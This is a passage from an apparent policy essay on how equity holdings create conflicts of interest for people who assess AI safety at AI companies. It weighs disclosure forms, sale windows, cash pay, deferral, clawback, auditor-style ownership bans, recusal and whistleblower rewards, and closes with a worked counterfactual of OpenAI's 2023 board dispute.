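Advisers in the coin experiment also couldn't give up their conflict. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) let advisers choose whether to have one, and those who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid it, so that they could report having none. A safety researcher might similarly sell her shares to write "none" on a form. This effect is probably the best argument for disclosure, because it occurs even if readers ignore the form. It would be much weaker for someone who can't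 yet sell her shares.

It is uncertain whether expert readers use disclosures, but doctors did in one experiment. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) sent 269 American doctors descriptions of invented drug trials that varied in quality and funder. The odds that a doctor would prescribe the drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the government had. Doctors discounted even the well-designed company trials, so some may have rejected good evidence because of the disclosure.

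John and colleagues (2019) found no such reaction at a real journal, *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, when they randomized whether reviewers of about 1,480 manuscripts saw the authors' conflict of interest statements. The two groups' average quality scores were almost identical, at 2.70 and 2.74 out of 5. Reviewers may not have read the statements, or may not have known how much to adjust their scores. A reader who learns that an assessor owns $10 million of shares likewise has no formula for how much to correct the assessor's findings.

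Together, these studies support giving detailed disclosures to people who can act on them, such as directors, trustees and outside evaluators. These people can ask for the raw data, get a second opinion or ask a conflicted assessor to step aside. Most members of the public can respond only by trusting the report a little less.

### A disclosure form for safety assessments

A useful form could be short. Everyone who leads a risk assessment, approves its conclusions or decides on redactions would complete it on the day they sign. Senior federal officials already use the value bands below, and the answers are invented.

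| Item | Example answer |
|---|---|
| Role in the assessment | Lead author of one section |
| Stake in the company, vested and unvested | $5 million to $25 million |
| Next vesting date and amount | Within three months; $250,001 to $500,000 |
| Next chance to sell | After the 2026 results |
| Sale already planned | Yes; $1 million to $5 million |
| Stakes in other AI companies | OpenAI; $1 million to $5 million |
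| Job offers or talks with other AI companies | None |

The dates matter as much as the total, as the earlier example of the skipped safety test showed. Outside evaluators could use the same form, with an extra line for past jobs and consulting. Some evaluators already publish related information. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* gives the percentage of its revenue that came from the staff of each AI company.

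Wide dollar bands don't show how much of a person's wealth is at stake. Daniel Kokotajlo's OpenAI equity was worth about $2 million, which is modest by the standards of AI companies, but it was most of his family's wealth. The form could ask whether the stake is more than half of what the assessor's household owns. Readers would learn more about the pressure on her from the answer than from the dollar value, but the question is much more personal.

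The case for privacy is strong. A public list of people with $20 million and the dates when they can cash it out would help thieves, blackmailers and fraudsters. Rival companies could time their job offers to the vesting dates. Colleagues would learn who was paid more. Some good researchers might refuse to sign assessments, leaving the work to people who mind publicity less or have less experience. Directors and top executives accept this exposure in return for power and very high pay, but a researcher two years out of university hasn't agreed to those terms.

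The company could meet most of these objections by publishing the answers as totals. It might state in a risk report that nine people led or approved the report, that six of them held more than $5 million of the company's equity, that four could sell shares within three months and that two owned equity in a rival. It would send the forms with names to the board, the trustees and the outside evaluator. In a team of two or three, even totals could reveal one person's finances, so the company could combine several reports or use wider bands.

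Disclosing only total staff holdings would protect researchers from most of the danger, but it would also hide which assessor was preparing to sell shares while writing a disputed passage. Outsiders would have to rely on the evaluator to notice the conflict. This would work better if the evaluator had the right to publish a warning without the company's consent, including when the person with the conflict was a founder or senior executive whose holdings were already public.

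## Ways to design pay and decisions around the conflict

Disclosing an employee's shares warns other people about them but leaves her financial interest in place. A company can reduce that interest by changing when she can sell her shares or the form of her pay. It can also give the most sensitive decisions to people without a stake, or reduce what employees stand to lose by objecting. Nobody seems to have tested these changes in a dispute at an AI company, so most of the evidence comes from banking, auditing and whistleblowing in other industries.

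### Regular sale windows

A private company could promise to let employees sell shares every quarter and publish a rule for how much each person may sell. The board would then no longer decide each year whether employees get any cash, and each sale date would matter less. Suppose an employee has $8 million of vested shares and may sell 40% of them a year. A badly timed dispute would threaten a $3.2 million payout if the company held one sale a year, but only $800,000 if it held four, and her next chance to sell would come three months later.

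Staff at listed companies already have something similar, since they can usually trade after each financial results announcement. A timetable can still release shares very unevenly. The number of SpaceX's publicly traded shares more than doubled when the first part of its staggered lock-up ended in 2026, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*.

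Sale windows reduce exposure only for employees who sell, and Anthropic's employees sold less in early 2026 than investors wanted to buy. A promise to hold sales is also hardest to keep in a bad year, when buyers are scarce and the company needs its cash. According to 金融界, OpenAI and Anthropic both expect to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing. A company could put the money for the next two sales in an account that its board can't use for anything else. But if a dispute wrecks the company, employees' unsold shares lose their value whatever the sale schedule.

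A stricter version would make employees choose their sale dates and amounts months ahead. 董 reported in *Anthropic考虑IPO后要求所有员工按固定计划卖股，打破行业惯例* that Anthropic was considering this for all staff in July 2026 but had not decided. Anthropic reportedly wanted to keep sharing information freely with staff without exposing them to accusations of insider trading. Only 13% of S&P 100 companies required or encouraged even their directors and executives to trade solely through such plans.

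A preset selling plan stops an employee from rushing to sell when she sees a bad test result. But she knows when her next sale will happen, so she might prefer the bad news to come out after it. Selling a small amount every week would give her less reason to want that delay.

### Sale terms that survive a change of chief executive

A tender offer could bar the buyer from withdrawing or cutting the price because the company replaced its chief executive or directors. A board could then change the leadership without automatically putting the staff's payout in doubt. At OpenAI in 2023, a leadership change put the payout in doubt within a day. Merger contracts often list events that don't release the buyer, such as a general fall in the market, so lawyers know how to write this kind of term. No AI company seems to have published a tender offer with one.

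The buyer would object that it is paying partly for the chief executive, but a discount could compensate it for the risk of a dismissal. If an investor buying $1 billion of shares sees a 10% chance that the board will dismiss the chief executive before closing, and expects the company to lose 40% of its value if that happens, the expected loss is $40 million, which a 4% discount would cover. An engineer selling $1.3 million of shares would give up $52,000 in return for a much safer sale.

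The objection that the board may know something the buyer doesn't is harder to answer. OpenAI's directors were planning to dismiss Altman while investors were preparing to buy. A careful investor would ask the company to confirm that no such plan exists. Directors with a secret plan could not truthfully confirm this, and refusing would reveal the plan. The buyer would therefore have to accept the risk without that assurance, and would want a bigger discount.

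Buyers would probably also insist on a right to withdraw if a large part of the technical staff resigned. This is reasonable and could even help the board, because a mass resignation would then put the sale at risk, while the dismissal alone would not. As a compromise on price, the buyer might be allowed to delay the purchase by 60 days and then pay no less than 80% of the agreed amount.

A contract may let staff hold an investor to a purchase it doesn't want, but the investor may then stay away from the next sale. The company can avoid this problem by buying the shares itself, as OpenAI did in August 2026, but then the staff depend on the board they may be fighting.

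### More cash and less stock

Employees who receive more of their pay in cash have less to lose when the share price falls. For years, Netflix let its staff choose how much of their pay to take in stock options. The accounting studies of ordinary employees' options provide weak evidence that smaller holdings would make staff more willing to report problems.

Labs can't easily use cash to replace the equity employees already own. Anthropic's staff held about $232 billion of equity at the listing, and Mowshowitz found in the first public prospectus that the company had $131 billion on hand, so it could not have bought them all out.

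Future pay is more manageable. If Anthropic's new stock awards matched OpenAI's 2025 average of $1.5 million per employee, they would total about $8 billion a year for 5,300 people. Paying half of that in cash would be expensive but possible. It would cost about $4 billion, close to the $3.9 billion of positive cash flow that Mowshowitz reports for the first half of 2026.

If employees can choose their own mix of stock and cash, those who expect fast growth will take the stock, and those who expect delays or strict regulation will take the cash. The largest stakes could then end up with the people who least want to slow down.

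### Growth ceilings and diversification

A ceiling on the value of an award, like the one on OpenAI's PPUs, limits how much its holder can gain from the company moving faster. OpenAI removed its ceilings in the recapitalisation, just as its valuation had grown large enough for some of them to limit payouts. This suggests that a ceiling won't last once it costs enough people a lot of money.

Diversification means swapping shares in one company for a broad mix of investments. An employee who moves $8 million from Anthropic shares into a fund with 2% of its money in Anthropic then has only $160,000 invested in the company. If she bought a fund of AI companies instead, she would care less about Anthropic's position against its rivals but just as much about whether governments slow the whole industry.

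Selling a small part of a stake does little to diversify it. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks*, reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders filed to sell $1.96 billion of stock. Each sold about 1.4% of their stake, so their interest in the share price hardly changed. Other employees can't all diversify quickly. Their 2.9 billion options and awards are more than two and a half times the 1.127 billion shares that MarketWatch counts in the whole offering, and heavy selling would push the price down for everyone still waiting to sell.

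### Deferred pay in banking

Deferral makes people wait for part of their pay, so that problems can emerge before they collect it. It is meant for anyone who could profit from a risky decision and leave before the damage appears. Banks have used it widely since the 2008 financial crisis, and the UK has detailed rules for "material risk takers", the staff whose decisions could seriously harm the bank.

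The Bank of England's *PS21/25* (2025) relaxed those rules. The table applies them to a senior manager with a £1 million bonus. The earlier waiting times come from the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025*, and the recovery period comes from the law firm Stephenson Harwood.

| Rule | Before | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount deferred | £600,000 | £468,000 |
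| Minimum deferral | Up to 7 years | 4 years |
| Further wait before selling deferred shares | 6–12 months | None |
| Period in which the bank can take pay back | 7 years | 7 years |

The new amount is 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus plus 60% of the rest. At least half of the whole bonus must be paid in shares or similar instruments. The regulators also expect a bank to freeze vesting for anyone under an investigation that could reduce their pay.

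The regulators chose a four-year deferral partly because their own analysis found that banks discover 70% of the bad outcomes of risk-taking within four years, and fewer than half within three. They rely partly on clawback for the remaining 30% or so. The analysis helps in setting the length of the deferral, but it doesn't measure whether deferral made any banker more careful.

The regulators also wanted to help British banks attract staff and to match other countries' rules. They shortened the deferral period partly for these reasons, even though they have legal power over a whole industry, so a single AI company would probably find a seven-year deferral very hard to keep.

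Copying the bankers' rules would also pick out the wrong people. Banks must consider treating the top 0.3% of earners as risk takers. At Anthropic, that rule would cover 16 people, probably founders and executives, and leave out a researcher whose test report could delay a release. The company would instead have to choose people by what they decide or approve.

A more basic problem with deferring pay in shares is that, although it helps with slow-building risks, it leaves people with more unsold stock when a governance dispute breaks out. A company could avoid this by deferring a fixed sum of cash. Suppose a manager who approves releases has $6 million deferred for four years and would lose all of it after a serious safety failure that she could have prevented. If the money is in shares, a hurried release that raises the price by 20% earns her $1.2 million. Cash would leave her with the same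 $6 million to lose but no gain from the price rise.

A rival could undo the threat by paying her the $6 million to move. AI companies have the money for it. Altman has claimed that Meta offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

### Clawback and safety bonuses

Clawback lets a company take back pay that someone has already received, including from people who profited and left before anyone found the problem. UK banks can claw back pay for at least five years, and Stephenson Harwood notes that the 2025 rules also require them to consider cutting the pay of managers further up the chain after a failure of risk management. In the United States, Nasdaq requires listed companies to recover executives' incentive pay if it was based on financial results that later proved wrong. Normally, that rule does not cover shares that vest only with time, and a misleading safety report does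 not trigger it.

Wells Fargo's board took back about $75 million from two former executives in 2017, after the bank's staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The case shows that companies can recover large sums, but the board recovered this money only after years of misconduct. Someone who expects to lose $5 million if a failure comes out also has a strong reason to hide it. AI company staff have cause to distrust clawbacks, because OpenAI's old terms let the company cut a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero. A usable clawback would need a short list of triggers and a decision-maker outside management.

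Companies can tie bonuses to safety to give people a financial reason to be careful. UK regulators encourage banks to consider risk-management failures, and senior managers' performance against regulatory priorities, when setting bonuses. Microsoft began tying part of its top executives' pay to cybersecurity in 2024.

A safety bonus is usually small compared with an employee's equity. For someone with $8 million of shares, a $200,000 award is worth as much as a 2.5% rise in the share price. The bonus can also fail if employees improve the measure without improving safety. Wells Fargo employees opened false accounts because the bank pressed them to meet sales targets. An AI company that paid for a low number of incidents would give staff a reason not to report them, and one that paid for completed tests would get many easy tests.

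The quality of risk reporting might be a better measure than a count. An outside reviewer could compare a sample of risk assessments with what happened over the next two years, and the company could pay employees whose assessments proved accurate, even if their reports delayed a product. The reviewer's judgment would be harder to game than a count because it would be slower and more subjective, though employees could also dispute it more easily.

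### The auditors' rule

Auditors check a company's accounts for investors, who can't do so themselves. People who test AI models for the public have a similar role. The SEC's Rule 2-01 (2021) sets out what an auditor may own.

Auditors covered by the rule, their spouses and their dependants may not have any direct investment in the client, however small. The SEC says the people covered include "the audit engagement team and those in the chain of command". Covered auditors may hold a diversified fund that owns some of the client's shares, as long as they own no more than 5% of the fund. Anyone who inherits the client's shares must sell them within 30 days of being able to. An audit team member who wants a senior financial job at the client generally has to leave a gap of about a year between the two roles, or the audit firm loses its independence.

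Under the SEC's *Final Rule*, an auditor can fail the independence test without proof of bias, if a reasonable investor who knew the outward facts would doubt the auditor's impartiality. The *Final Rule* explains that people can generally judge someone's state of mind only from such facts.

The ban's effect is hard to measure because it covers nearly all auditors of listed American companies, which leaves no similar group without it for comparison. It doesn't remove every financial interest. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron until Enron's accounting fraud came out in 2001. The firm had earned $52 million in fees from Enron in 2000, which gave it a reason to please the company even without owning its shares.

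The rule would suit outside evaluators of AI models quite well. It would bar them and their partners from owning shares in the company and make them wait before taking certain jobs there. It would work less well inside Anthropic, because a tester who sold her shares would still report, through her managers, to Dario Amodei, who has about $20 billion of stock. To follow the auditors' example, the company would have to let the safety assessors report to directors who own no stock in it.

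### Safety staff without equity

Under a narrower reform, labs would pay the people who lead or approve risk assessments in cash or a diversified fund, and have them sell their existing shares as soon as the lock-up allows. This would remove the largest individual financial pressure in the earlier examples, where one researcher's report could change the value of her shares by $160,000. Anthropic already thinks outside evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

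Paying 200 people $1.5 million a year each in cash instead of stock would cost $300 million a year, about 0.2% of the cash Anthropic had on hand. It would be harder to make up for the growth they would miss. Someone who took cash in early 2026 would have seen colleagues' shares rise several-fold by November, and the company might have to pay her well above the stock's initial value to keep her.

She would also remain an employee. Her manager could still withhold a promotion or dismiss her, and she might not want to annoy a product team with stock if she hoped to join it. Colleagues may tell her less about a model's problems if they think she has nothing to gain from its release. Reporting to a director without equity would help with the pressure from her manager but could make colleagues even less open with her.

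### Recusal

A recusal rule requires people with a personal interest in a decision to withdraw from it. This prevents the interest from influencing the vote while letting them keep their shares. OpenAI promised a similar rule in 2019 for directors with stakes. American federal judges must step aside if they, their spouse or a minor child at home owns even one share of a company in the case.

The Wall Street Journal found in 2021 that 131 of those judges had broken the rule by hearing 685 cases involving companies in which they or their families held shares. Many said they had been unaware of the conflict, so a recusal rule needs someone other than the conflicted person to check the holdings.

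Recusal can also shift power considerably on a small board. Suppose Dario and Daniela Amodei both hold Anthropic board seats filled by shareholders, and they withdrew from all votes on whether to delay a model. With every seat full, the majority held by the trust's directors would grow from four to three to four to one. The founders could still answer questions before leaving the room, so the other directors could draw on their knowledge but might still be influenced by them.

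Recusal doesn't work for the workforce as a whole, because almost every employee has the same financial interest and nobody can order staff not to have opinions about who runs the company.

### Trustees without equity and outside review

A company can give the final say to people who have never had a financial stake in it, such as Anthropic's trustees, who are paid only for their time and service. This keeps the trustees' own financial interests out of the decision, but founders and employees, who do have a stake, may together be able to overrule them.

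The main test in a crisis of giving control to people without equity came at OpenAI in 2023, when the outside directors could act against the staff's financial interests but could not make their decision last. A governing body without equity needs information, money and a plan for keeping the company running, as well as the legal right to decide.

Outside reviewers can supply some of the information. Homewood and colleagues propose that reviewers check whether an AI company follows its own safety rules and that the company delay certain actions until it complies in key areas. They cite research showing that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit and that they sometimes tell reviewers about problems they haven't told senior managers. Other employees may censor themselves when talking to an outsider.

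Reviewers also create a security risk. One study that Homewood and colleagues cite counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. A reviewer whom the company pays and can replace also has the same kind of interest as Arthur Andersen had. If the trustees or a regulator chose the reviewer and set the fee, management would have less control over both.

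### Vesting after a principled resignation

A company could let an employee who resigns over a safety concern keep vesting for another six or twelve months, so that they lose less equity by leaving and saying why. Executives' contracts often give them extra vesting if they resign for an agreed "good reason", such as a large cut in their duties. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before his first shares were due, and would have received them under a six-month rule.

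The company would have to decide which resignations count. If managers judged whether an objection was principled, they could reward polite critics and refuse the others. A simpler rule would count any resignation by an employee who had put a specific safety concern in writing to the board or an outside reviewer at least a month earlier. Some people would write such a letter just to collect the shares. That would cost the company money, but it would also give the board a written record of concerns it might not otherwise have received.

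Continued vesting keeps the critic's wealth tied to the company she is criticising. A fixed cash payment, based on the share price on the day she leaves, would avoid that. The rule should also exclude joint resignations meant to force out a board. If it protected the unvested stock of 700 people who resigned together, they would lose less money by leaving, which would strengthen their threat to do so.

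### Equal access to sales

A binding rule could require a private company to offer everyone with vested shares, including former staff, the same price, date and percentage limit in each share sale. The company could then not punish critics by excluding them from a sale.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both moved this way. OpenAI changed its policy in 2024, and Gülen (2026) reported in *Anthropic offers staff $6B share sale at staggering $350B valuation* that Anthropic's February 2026 sale was open to current and former employees. But a company can keep its discretion by deciding who counts as "eligible". Writing the rule into the share agreement would be safer than leaving it in a policy the board can change, because a former employee could enforce the agreement in court.

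### Rewards for whistleblowers

The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties their information leads to. These awards offset the money an employee with shares expects to lose by reporting her company. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) recommends a similar scheme for AI, probably with higher percentages.

They drew 30 cases at random from public lists of well-known whistleblowers. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries.

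| What Beri and Baker looked for | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| At least partly moral motive | At least 87% |
| A grudge | At least 33% |
| A financial motive | 27% |
| Retaliation | 57–67% |
| Damage to the whistleblower's career | 43–57% |

The ranges allow for cases with missing information. Moral motives seem to matter far more than money here, but only four of the 30 people had used a legal process that could have paid them a reward. The low figure for money may therefore mostly reflect how rarely anyone offered a reward.

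The sample has other limits, which Beri and Baker acknowledge. It includes only people who spoke up successfully and became known for it, so it can't show how many employees had the same moral concerns but stayed silent, the people a reward is meant to reach. Only two of the 30 appear to have hesitated because of the harm to their organisation. The proportion might be much higher among people who hold millions of dollars in their employer's shares.

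Protecting whistleblowers matters at least as much as rewarding them. At least 43% of these whistleblowers held back for a time because they feared retaliation, and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act on their report. Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually reported it outside.

A reward also has to be large enough to cover what an employee could lose by reporting. The employee in the earlier example would lose $800,000. If her report has a one-in-four chance of leading to a penalty and she would receive 30% of it, the penalty would have to be about $10.7 million for her expected reward to cover that loss. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

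EU penalties are a better fit, although the EU doesn't pay whistleblowers a share of them. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue on developers of general-purpose models. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion. Over four such quarters, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion, and a 10% share would be about $200 million.

Rewards attract weak claims too. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid 47 people. Beri and Baker argue that false tips do little harm as long as officials reject them reliably, which takes more staff than the SEC's programme has had. They also cite a review that found conflicting experiments on whether money could crowd out moral motives. An AI scheme would have the further problem that many dangerous decisions break no law and so lead to no penalty.

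### The 2023 dispute with different rules

Imagine a company like OpenAI in November 2023, with 770 employees and a sale of staff equity due to close in four weeks, that has already made some of these changes. Staff have had regular sale windows for two years. A change of chief executive does not cancel the pending sale, but the buyer may wait 60 days, pay as little as 80% of the agreed price, or withdraw if a quarter of the technical staff actually resign. The directors have no equity, and an outside reviewer they chose has standing access to the company.

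The board dismisses the chief executive. An engineer has units worth $8 million at the sale price and plans to sell $1.3 million of them now. She expects the company to lose 60% of its value unless he comes back.

| Rules in force | Expected loss on the units she is selling | Expected loss on the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2023, with the sale cancelled | $0.78 million | $4.02 million | $4.8 million |
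| Protected sale only | $0.26 million | $4.02 million | $4.28 million |
| Protected sale, and she sold half her units earlier | $0.26 million | $1.62 million | $1.88 million |

The protected sale cuts her total loss by only about a tenth, because it doesn't include most of her wealth. Earlier sales reduce the loss much more and leave her with $4 million in cash, before tax and at the current price, so the remaining loss would hurt less. New stock awards would offset some of this benefit.

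So on the first day she reads that the sale will go ahead within two months at no less than 80% of the price, and her colleagues have less reason to press her to sign a letter quickly. If a partner such as Microsoft offers everyone a job, they could lose the sale by accepting before the closing date. But they could still threaten to accept without losing it, and in 2023 the threat alone was enough.

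The reviewer could have helped the board at its weakest point by checking the executives' complaints with the people they concerned before the vote. The directors could then have given staff a summary within hours. Each extra interview makes it more likely that the chief executive hears of the plan and acts first, but a reviewer who already interviews staff every quarter would attract less attention.

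These rules would probably give the board weeks instead of days. They wouldn't reduce loyalty to the chief executive or stop a partner from offering to hire the whole company, and together those might still be enough to bring him back. But if 95% of staff signed a letter under these rules, it would be much better evidence that they had reasons other than the coming payout.

### Costs for hiring, retention and commitment

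Companies use equity to attract and keep staff, and almost every change that reduces the conflict makes that harder. Regular share sales can make employees rich enough to leave. Cash pay removes the incentive to stay until more shares vest, and long deferral makes a job less attractive than the same job at a rival. A company that adopted all these changes on its own could lose researchers to competitors that care less about safety, which might leave the public worse off.

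AI companies could avoid that disadvantage by all adopting the same rules. But competitors that agree on how to pay their staff may break antitrust law, so a common standard would probably have to come from a regulator, as it did for bankers. The narrower measures need no such agreement. Giving employees equal access to share sales costs a company little, and paying 200 safety assessors in cash is a small expense compared with its spending on computing.

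Equity can also make employees feel that the company is partly theirs, and some would see taking it away from safety staff as a sign of distrust. Raising their cash pay wouldn't fully solve that. It might help if the company presented safety roles as positions of authority, with direct access to the board, and let people return to ordinary stock pay after a few years and a waiting period.

A more serious objection is that people without a stake may be less informed and less careful. A part-time trustee on a fixed fee may skim a report that someone who stands to lose $10 million will read closely. The OpenAI board's firing of Altman in 2023 only weakly supports this objection. The directors without equity had not fully checked the complaints against him, but neither had Sutskever, whose stake was worth roughly $700 million.

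Owners study the risks that affect the price of their shares, and may have little reason to study the rest. Judges come to understand complicated cases without owning shares in the companies involved, because they have time, staff and the power to demand evidence. Trustees and equity-free directors would need all three. A trustee who meets the company a few times a year and sees only what management sends would remain poorly informed even with a large shareholding.
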